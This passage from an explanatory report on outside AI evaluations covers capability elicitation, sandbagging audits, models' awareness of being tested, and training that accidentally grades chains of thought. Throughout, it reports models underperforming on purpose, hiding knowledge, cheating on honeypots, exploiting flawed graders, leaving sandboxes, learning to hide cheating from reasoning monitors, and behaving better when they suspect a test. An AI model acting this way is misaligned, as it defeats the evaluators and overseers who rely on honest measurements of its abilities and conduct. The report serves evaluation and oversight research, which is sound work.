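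Better tools are needed most where outputs cannot answer the question. Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for signs that its models recognise a test without mentioning it. In the code experiment, researchers could change the names and see what happened, but they have no equally simple way to check whether the tools are right about a model's unspoken recognition of a test.

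## Can black-box tests show that a model lacks a dangerous ability?

Black-box tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if they bring out its best performance, and an evaluator who can only send questions can't reliably tell whether they have. Retraining the model before testing it has worked better in experiments, although it can fail too. An outsider checking whether a model lacks an ability therefore needs permission to retrain it, but doesn't need a copy of its weights.

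Developers and regulators have good reason to want evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model without dangerous knowledge, like the first company's chatbot in the nerve agent example, is of little use to an attacker even if its filters fail or someone steals its weights.

OpenAI made a claim of this kind in August 2025, when it released two gpt-oss models. Anyone can download the models' weights and run them on their own computer, where no company can filter the requests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), staff retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the "High" level of capability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful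 help in creating known biological threats.

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) points out that decisions about release and oversight treat a low score as evidence that an ability is absent. But luck aside, a test can only set a minimum:

measured score ≤ best score the model could achieve

Evaluators call the effort to close this gap elicitation.

### Why a score may be too low

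A model may score poorly on a test of a dangerous ability because it refuses to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that in OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing with filters off or by using a helpful-only version of the model.

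A model may also fail a test because testers prompted it badly or left out a tool it needed. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to retraining the model, improving the prompts and connecting whatever tools work best. The company says its effort should match the resources of the attackers it is worried about. The paper rates the framework fairly well on this but says it should include specifics, such as how much computing power the company would use for retraining.

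Testing with too few attempts can also make a model seem to lack an ability. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking problems. An attacker looking for weaknesses in published code could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not. In biology, they asked the model each question several times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its results.

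Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. If evaluators have to use the public service, limits on the number of requests may also leave them with too few answers for a statistically meaningful result.

Finally, a model may sandbag, or perform below its true ability, so it can do badly in a test and still have the dangerous ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A dishonest developer could train a model to do badly in safety tests. An honest developer could try to remove dangerous knowledge but only hide it. A model might also do badly on purpose to avoid restrictions.

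Outputs alone occasionally reveal sandbagging. A model that knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. If it gets only 10, this is very unlikely to be chance, and the model probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect patients who fake memory problems. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers, so this check could easily miss them. The check also can't distinguish a model that knows nothing from one that answers at random on purpose.

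### A test of the testers

Taylor and colleagues, of AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, ran an auditing game to see whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. It also chose the tests, which covered reasoning, programming, advanced science, hacking and noughts and crosses. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. A referee enforced the rules and judged the blue team's evidence.

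For each sandbagging model, the red team had a secret trigger that restored its performance. Under the rules, the trigger had to raise the model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test, to prove the model had the ability. One sandbagging model, Cedar, underperformed on many tests, while the other, Oak, underperformed only in hacking. The three honest models had to score within five points of the models the red team had made them from. Two of them had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, so the blue team couldn't treat every oddity as a sign of sandbagging.

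The blue team had the weights of all five models, which is far more access than most outside evaluators get. In the first phase, which lasted 160 person-hours, it could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not retrain the models. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could retrain them. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging:

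| Model | Actual behaviour | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

The blue team classified only one model correctly in the first phase. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. The team even concluded that Cedar was the only model it could confidently recommend for deployment. The team's percentages may overstate its real confidence, because it had to assign at least 90% to each sandbagging model to win.

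Reading transcripts produced many false alarms. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspicious, because a model trying to look average might aim for about half. Yew was a padded copy of a small model that the blue team already had as a trusted reference, and the added layers did nothing. Because Yew looked larger, the team expected more from it and found some of its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

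The blue team also tried many system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and looked for unexpected improvements. But the honest models responded to prompts too, and Yew improved more than Cedar. The team judged only Oak correctly, after a prompt raised Oak's hacking score by eight points.

The blue team trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar on many tests, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on the result. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and did not work on Oak. More recently, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) noted that such probes vary in performance between models and generalise poorly across types of deception.

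Black-box methods had done better in an easier trial game, in which the blue team had 40 person-hours and the red team made little effort to fool it. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged none of the other three. Reading and prompting may be enough to catch careless sandbagging, but an evaluator who finds nothing can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it well.

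### What one worked example changed

In the second phase, the blue team trained each model it had time for on a single correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model. The team then measured how much the model's score on the test rose. Cedar's score rose so much that the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. The team also became less suspicious of Maple, and finished with two of the five models classified correctly.

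It got Oak wrong this time because it ran out of time to train the model on a hacking example. Training Oak on reasoning and programming examples had not improved its hacking. After the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, they trained Oak on one hacking solution and its score rose by about 35 points. An evaluator therefore needs to retrain a model on the ability being tested, because retraining on something else can be falsely reassuring.

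One example restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it also improved some honest ones. Baobab gained 10 points in science, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on some reasoning questions. Nearly every model became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always made the same replies and the model could repeat the winning moves from its example. Even Oak's improvement was hard to interpret. The red team's trigger had raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so the rest of the gain probably came from ordinary improvement.

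Retraining is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. This is a serious weakness for anyone who needs to know whether a developer or a model has been deceptive. A claim of inability is easier to check, because an evaluator only needs to know what the model can do after retraining, not why it did badly before.

Other techniques that seemed promising did not work reliably. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not raise either sandbagging model's scores. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) had claimed that small random changes to the weights reliably reveal sandbagging, because they can improve a sandbagging model's performance. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this after the game. On average, the best score with noise was 9% higher than the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% higher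 where it was not, but the results varied too much to separate the two cases reliably.

The game has important limitations. The red team planted the sandbagging directly, and one example may not be enough to remove sandbagging that a model developed on its own. But a model that had to decide for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its chain of thought and be easier to catch. The trial and the main game together used only ten models and one blue team, too few to give a reliable success rate for any method. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers.

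### When retraining might fail

For some of the most worrying tasks, such as original research, evaluators may not have correct solutions to train a model on. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested whether weaker models could provide the examples and grade the answers instead. The researchers made a model sandbag, then tried to recover its abilities in mathematics, science and programming.

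Examples written by a moderately weaker model recovered most of the lost performance. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that examples from a much weaker model recovered only 40% of it in mathematics. Rewarding good answers without giving examples first almost always failed, because the model learned to write convincing wrong answers that the weaker grader accepted. Giving examples first and then rewarding good answers recovered 88% to 99%.

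This worked only when the model could not distinguish training from real use. When it could, the same method recovered 36% of the model's ability in mathematics instead of 88%, and 60% in science instead of 99%. The model could answer well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) also reports that some models with planted behaviours resisted retraining intended to bring out their abilities. Evaluation awareness could therefore undermine retraining as well as ordinary tests. A low score after retraining is stronger evidence of inability than a low score before it, but not proof.

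### Retraining as an estimate of the upper limit

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared retraining with prompting on models that were supposed to have lost a dangerous kind of knowledge. They started with a small Llama model that answered 70% of biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. They then applied eight methods of "unlearning", which try to remove knowledge without damaging the model's other abilities. They tested 65 models, including versions saved partway through unlearning.

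The top-rated method reduced the score to 26%, so an evaluator who only asked the questions would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack using prompts raised the score only to 28%. But the best attack that altered the weights or activations raised it to 66%, close to the original, so unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

Relearning the biology during retraining probably explains little of the result. For six of the eight methods, a single weight update based on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points, and a model could hardly learn so much biology in one step. Only one method resisted retraining well, and the model it produced had trouble writing fluently.

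On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two forms of retraining did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack. When AISI contributed a private attack that most of the researchers had not seen, retraining matched or beat it on 60 models. Retraining therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what a new prompt might achieve, but the exceptions show that it isn't an upper limit. All 65 models came from one small Llama model, and larger models may behave differently.

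Wallace and colleagues applied the same idea to gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI was about to release. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, and used OpenAI's best training methods to work out what such an attacker could achieve. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, then to do better at biology using a web browser and at hacking using suitable tools.

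Before retraining, the model scored zero on the written biology questions and, when given no hints, on hacking tests in simulated networks, but only the hacking score was good evidence that it lacked the ability. After retraining, it did better on the biology questions than human experts, who scored about 20%. Retraining made no difference to its score on the hacking tests. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks. It failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon, and further training on hacking did not correct these general faults.

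That evidence applies only to gpt-oss, not to newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's Zero Energy network. Even for gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they might have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training data was fairly small and did not cover every relevant skill, and their tools were basic. An attacker might also get further by training the model on the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data.

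After retraining, gpt-oss still scored below OpenAI's proprietary o3 model overall, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level. This comparison made the result more convincing, but it relied on OpenAI's own judgement of o3, and the company had an obvious interest in releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI did publish enough of its results for outsiders to question the conclusion.

### Permission to retrain

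Developers of proprietary models could object that retraining exaggerates the danger, because customers who can only send prompts cannot alter the weights. For Che and colleagues' best unlearned model, the difference was between 28% and 66%. The objection is reasonable if the claim covers only what customers can do through the company's service. It is weaker if someone might steal the weights or if the company lets customers retrain the model, as some do.

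To check the stronger claim, that the model lacks the ability even after retraining, an evaluator has to choose examples of the ability, have the model trained on them, and test the retrained model with suitable tools and many attempts. This is a form of white-box access, but the evaluator does not have to read activations or hold the weights. The evaluator could send the examples to the developer to train on, then question the retrained model as usual.

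OpenAI's study of gpt-oss came close to this. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI to run four more biology tests on the retrained model, which did about as well as o3 on average. But OpenAI had done the retraining, so the result still depended on how hard the company had tried.

Developers could also add retraining to a CMIP-style exchange. Each would retrain its model using a common recipe and publish its scores before and after, much as climate centres run special experiments to isolate a model's forcing. This would reveal more than ordinary scores, but developers would have an incentive to put little effort into the retraining. Outsiders would need to know which examples and tools each developer used and how much computing, and ideally they could repeat the retraining with their own examples.

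Retraining also carries risks for the developer. To test whether a model can be made dangerous, an evaluator may have to make a dangerous version of it. Charnock and colleagues warn that the evaluator would also learn about the model's harmful abilities and how to get around its safeguards, information that would help attackers if it leaked.

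## Does good behaviour in a test show good behaviour in use?

Good behaviour in a test is strong evidence about real use only if the model would have acted the same way without suspecting that it was being tested. The newest models often suspect this, and experiments suggest that the suspicion can change how they behave. Retraining helps an evaluator find out what a model can do, but it also changes the model, so it can't show how the original tends to behave when a customer leaves it to work alone.

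Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, notes that people who run car crash tests don't have this problem. In one of Anthropic's tests, a program played a user who kept stating a strong political opinion, then switching to the opposite view as soon as the model answered. The third time, the model objected that people don't change their minds this way and said it suspected a test.

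### How awareness distorts a result

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model behaves much better when it suspects a test, and suspects one far more often in tests than in real use:

| | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the model suspects a test | 80% | 10% |
| Bad behaviour when it suspects a test | 1% | 1% |
| Bad behaviour when it does not | 11% | 11% |
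| Bad behaviour overall | 3% | 10% |

The evaluator would report a rate of 3%, less than a third of the real one. Running more trials would only measure the 3% more precisely.

If the model always mentioned its suspicion, the evaluator could discard those conversations and get an estimate of 11% from the rest, close to the true figure. But if the model mentions only half of its suspicions, the evaluator discards 40% of the conversations, and the model silently suspects a test in two thirds of those that remain. The estimate then falls to 4.3%. Anthropic says it examined Sonnet 4.5's internals as well as its words because a model may suspect a test without saying so.

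### How often models recognise tests

The simplest measure is the share of transcripts in which a model mentions, in its answer or chain of thought, that it may be in a test. In a study that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, this share rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, Hobbhahn (2025) described models that reasoned about what "the grader" wanted and searched for files with names such as "grader.py".

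Before Sonnet 4.5's release, three groups measured how often it said it might be in a test. In Anthropic's automated audits, the model voiced this suspicion or refused because of it in about 13% of transcripts. AISI found a rate of 16.6%, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo found unambiguous references to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The three figures differ because each group wrote its own scenarios, so the comparisons between models matter more than the rates. AISI also asked Sonnet 4.5 directly whether various situations were tests, and it did no better than earlier models. It may therefore have recognised tests about as well as they did, but mentioned them more readily.

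In 2026, models have continued to say more often that they suspect they are being tested. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more of this than in earlier models. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one new Anthropic model, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, describes research by Neo Research in which the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also recognised evaluations.

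Counting how often a model says it is being tested can overstate or understate its awareness of tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on tests about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of the rise to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, rather than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Different measures can also disagree. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Opus 4.8 voiced more awareness of being tested than Opus 4.7, but results from the automated testing program Petri showed the opposite, and Anthropic seemed confident that Petri's results were wrong.

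A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of this in Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain information about what the model was computing. Some descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 had identified its situation as a test, though its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

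*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares models' internal representations, their written output, and their responses when researchers alter their activations. These three measures did not reliably agree. The paper also reports that evaluation awareness was present in saved checkpoints of Olmo, an open model, from before it had learned to act as an assistant. Developers may therefore be unable to prevent it by changing only the later stages of training.

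Anthropic now also uses model internals to score evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method used for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The figures don't show whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

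### What models do when they suspect a test

Anthropic observed that models which mention being tested rarely go on to do anything harmful. Suspicion may not be the reason, because the crudest temptations are also the easiest to recognise as tests, and a model might refuse them anyway. To find out whether suspicion matters, researchers have to vary how suspicious the model is while keeping the temptation the same.

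Apollo and OpenAI edited models' reasoning to remove or add signs of awareness that they were being tested. Hobbhahn reports that harmful covert behaviour became more common when these signs were removed and less common when they were added. This method requires control over the chain of thought, which ordinary customers don't have.

Outsiders can use a cruder method, which is to tell a model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a "honeypot", a task that offers a tempting way to cheat, and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, roughly a third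 of the rate for Opus 5.5. But it did exploit a flawed grader in an ordinary programming task. The work took a few days and included only one such task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They are more consistent with Fable 5.2 having learned to recognise honeypots than with it having become generally honest.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November, that compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. The test measured whether a model heeded warnings it came across during a task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real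 ones. Yet all six heeded warnings less often in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose help explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the genuine warning as a trick. The test cases matched the real cases only approximately, and the comparison covered only six models. Still, an evaluator can't correct for test awareness by assuming that it inflates every score.

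### Suppressing awareness from inside

An evaluator with white-box access can try to make the model stop treating a test as a test. He looks for a pattern in the activations linked to recognising tests. He then reruns the same scenarios while steering the model away from that pattern, by subtracting a multiple of it from the activations, and compares the behaviour with the original runs. In the invented example, perfect suppression would cut the model's suspicion from 80% to zero and raise the rate of bad behaviour from 3% to 11%.

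To find suitable patterns in Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to compare an earlier version of the model with the final one and identify the features whose activity on Anthropic's misconduct tests had grown most during training. Several of the top ten concerned fake or fictional content. One responded to false statements and made words such as "fake" and "suspicious" more likely. Another responded to text that seemed machine-generated. For one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured the features on the instructions alone, so the increase there could not have come from anything the model wrote about a test.

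When Anthropic suppressed patterns of this kind, Sonnet 4.5 could become more willing to help with misuse and to go along with scenarios that led it towards bad behaviour. The size of the change depended on the scenario and the pattern. But even in the worst case, it behaved no worse than Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4, and in most cases better. Anthropic concluded that awareness explained part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over those models on certain tests.

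Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, although it acknowledged that its experiments could have missed one. It suspects instead that recognising a test makes the model draw more on its ethical principles. Even if the cause is harmless, the test still makes the model look safer than it is, which is a problem for anyone who needs to predict its behaviour in use.

The experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a similar result. Anthropic found that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested led to "modest increases" in some bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other tests (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that this awareness had only modest effects on behaviour so far, although the model's internals could largely distinguish tests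 from real use.

The effect on the newest model is much less clear. cheema argues that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This makes some of the model's best results hard to interpret. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios. The figure was 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Awareness could explain some of the drop, but probably not all, because Opus 5.5 scored about the same as Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's internal measure of awareness yet left the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios.

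### What else suppression might change

Suppressing the pattern linked to test awareness may also weaken a model's sense of what is fake or suspicious, so it might stop recognising a real criminal with a false story. It would then help with more misuse, as Anthropic observed, even if test awareness had nothing to do with it. Anthropic raised this possibility for Opus 4.6, suggesting that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. If so, the model would make the same check in real use, and suppression would make it look more dangerous than it is.

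*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Hewitt trained a single pattern that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found two patterns that each worked well for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated one. His results show that researchers can't assume a pattern has the same meaning at every strength, though he did not study evaluation awareness.

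Suppression may also degrade the model. If researchers change the activations too much, the model may write incoherent answers or stop following its instructions, and it might then fail to refuse a harmful request. To check for this, researchers can suppress unrelated patterns by the same amount and see whether bad behaviour rises just as much. They can also test whether the model still does ordinary tasks well.

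Attempts to suppress a model's awareness of being tested may also remove too little of it. thezvi notes that in Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6, steering reduced how often the model mentioned tests but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. A small change in behaviour might therefore mean that awareness matters little, or that most of it survived. Because suppression can exaggerate or understate the effect of awareness, its results don't set an upper or lower limit on bad behaviour in real use.

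### Making tests more like real use

An evaluator who can't read activations can try to remove signs that the model is being tested. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic filtered out needlessly implausible messages from its automated auditor. The model's scores for test awareness were about 25% higher without the filter, so the filter left most of the awareness in place. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. Anthropic also concedes that its models may recognise tests more consistently than it can measure.

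A test scenario that is realistic enough for one model may not be for the next. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that each generation of models is better at detecting invented data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response.

OpenAI has developed a method of testing new models with real conversations, described in its *Deployment Simulation*. Researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove its last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. They count how often each kind of fault occurs in the new replies and use these counts to forecast how often they will occur in use. After release, they measure the same faults in real conversations and compare the results with the forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that real contexts avoid most of the cues that let a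 model recognise a test.

The evidence for replay is encouraging. In a study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's researchers looked at types of bad behaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after the release. Replay had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts, which is barely better than chance. The replayed conversations were also much closer to real use than the challenging prompts were on measures of evaluation awareness.

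The 92% figure covers only the direction of fairly large changes, so it doesn't show how accurately replay predicts a fault's rate. Replay also can't easily find very rare faults, because the rule of three applies here too. It is harder to do when the model uses tools. If the new model asks to open a file that the old one never opened, the simulation has to invent the contents. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistencies in such replies can reveal the simulation.

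Outside evaluators can use replay without access to a model's internals, but they rarely have the private conversations it requires. OpenAI has examined whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share, could serve instead. It had five of its models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the replies for 19 kinds of fault, and compared the results with recent private traffic. It had reason to expect a mismatch, because people may not volunteer their most sensitive conversations and the way they use AI has changed since WildChat's creators collected the data. An outside evaluator could instead ask the developer to run the replay on private traffic and report the fault rates, but would then have to trust the developer's sampling and grading.

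### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness is a reason to give outside evaluators deeper access, including white-box access. A model that is capable of deception and can tell when it is being tested could appear harmless throughout an evaluation and behave differently in use. A clean result from an evaluator who sees only the model's behaviour would therefore be weak evidence about the models that matter most.

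Apollo met a milder version of this problem with Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no strategic deception in Apollo's tests, while the comparison models did so up to 12% of the time, depending on the task. But in at least some cases, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed strong awareness of being tested, and Apollo could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the good result. Anthropic could investigate further by suppressing the awareness, but an evaluator who can only read transcripts cannot do that. The evaluator can tell a model that it is being tested, as peralice did, but telling it that it isn't might only make it more suspicious.

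Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in getting more access, and the tools it asks for have not proved reliable. Karvonen and colleagues found that reading a model's activations did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict what caused a behaviour. Apollo makes a better case for allowing independent experiments than for expecting clear answers from them. At present, the developer chooses which patterns to suppress, how strongly and in which scenarios, and whether to publish the results. An outsider with white-box access could make those choices differently and try to measure the effect that cheema found missing from the Mythos 5.2 card.

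## Which safety questions need training records and logs?

Outsiders need a developer's training records and logs to answer questions about a model's past, such as whether training rewarded it for reasoning that looked innocent, or what its copies did inside the company before release. They cannot settle these questions by examining the finished model, even with full access to its weights, because models with different histories can behave alike. Climate scientists had the same difficulty judging whether tuning caused Kiehl's correlation.

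### When training rewards the look of the reasoning

A chain of thought is good evidence about sandbagging or evaluation awareness only if training did not reward the model for producing innocent-looking reasoning.

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which developers reward good answers. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and a grader scores the attempt. Training software then adjusts the weights to make whatever the model wrote before a high score more likely, including the chain of thought. If the grader sees only the answer, the reasoning changes mainly in ways that lead to better answers, but if the grader also sees the reasoning, the model can raise its score by changing the reasoning itself.

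Suppose a programming task is too hard for the model to solve honestly. The grader gives one point if the program passes its tests. A second grader does the same, but withholds the point if it reads an admission of cheating:

| What the model does | Grader sees only the answer | Grader also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1 | 1 |
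| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 |

The first grader gives the model no reason to keep quiet about cheating. Under the second, the model can score only by cheating silently, so training strengthens that behaviour. OpenAI found this effect in experiments. Its reasoning models often stated their intentions, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and another model could flag the misbehaviour. When OpenAI applied strong supervision directly to the chain of thought, models could learn to hide their intentions and continue to misbehave.

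An evaluator who finds no mention of cheating in a model's reasoning therefore can't tell whether the model is honest or has learned to leave cheating out. He could give the finished model tasks on which he can detect cheating by other means, then check whether its reasoning mentions it. But this would test only the kinds of misbehaviour he can provoke and recognise.

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, faced this problem when it reviewed GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI answer a new "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR's Lucas Sato later said that the published report left out the checklist's exact wording,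 but that the redactions had not affected the conclusions. Without that wording, readers cannot know precisely what assurances OpenAI gave.

The arrangement was similar a year later for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) received the full chain of thought and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

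A developer can sincerely give an evaluator a wrong answer about how it trained a model, because it may not have noticed its own errors. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes one such error in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, the program that calculates the model's score in training. The error had gone unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of its training. AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic was unsure how large the effect was, but acknowledged that it might have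 influenced the model's ability to keep secrets.

### How much accidental grading matters

OpenAI found the same kind of mistake in its own training. It built a system to detect when graders had seen chains of thought and used it to scan past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's conclusion that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

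OpenAI's two main arguments were that seeing the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that a measure of how well the chain of thought reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the mistake made no difference to this measure, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

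Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI but described a case that this evidence could miss. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts scored by a faulty grader, and loses points only then. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so the share of attempts in which training punished the admission would be:

0.1% × 1.5% = 0.0015%

That is 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) A training run with a million attempts would give the model only 15 chances to learn not to mention the wish, while a run with a billion would give it 15,000. OpenAI knows the real number of attempts but left it out of its post because the scale of its training is commercially sensitive. Redwood's reviewer considers this number the most important fact missing from the post.

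OpenAI also ran experiments in which it let graders see chains of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than the training of any of the released models, and the features of the reasoning that OpenAI examined did not change substantially. This is good evidence about those features, but a model might more easily lose a rare habit, such as occasionally admitting to a bad motive.

The reviewer concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of his added concern about releasing the affected models. He thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that training had suppressed signs of misaligned goals. But he wrote that the post was "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that OpenAI reports only what favours its conclusion. OpenAI had answered his most important questions by adding information to the post, but some of the post's claims still relied on evidence that OpenAI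 did not share.

Even a full record of what the graders saw would leave out indirect pressure on the model's reasoning. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes a developer who notices alarming passages in a model's reasoning and responds by training it on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the effect is hard to distinguish from directly rewarding the model for reasoning that looks good. Apollo therefore wants developers to record what they noticed during training and how they responded, and to show these records to outside reviewers.

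The records may also have to cover earlier models. Redwood's reviewer points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of previous ones. A model could then inherit misleading reasoning even if every grader in its own training saw only the answers.

### Trouble before release

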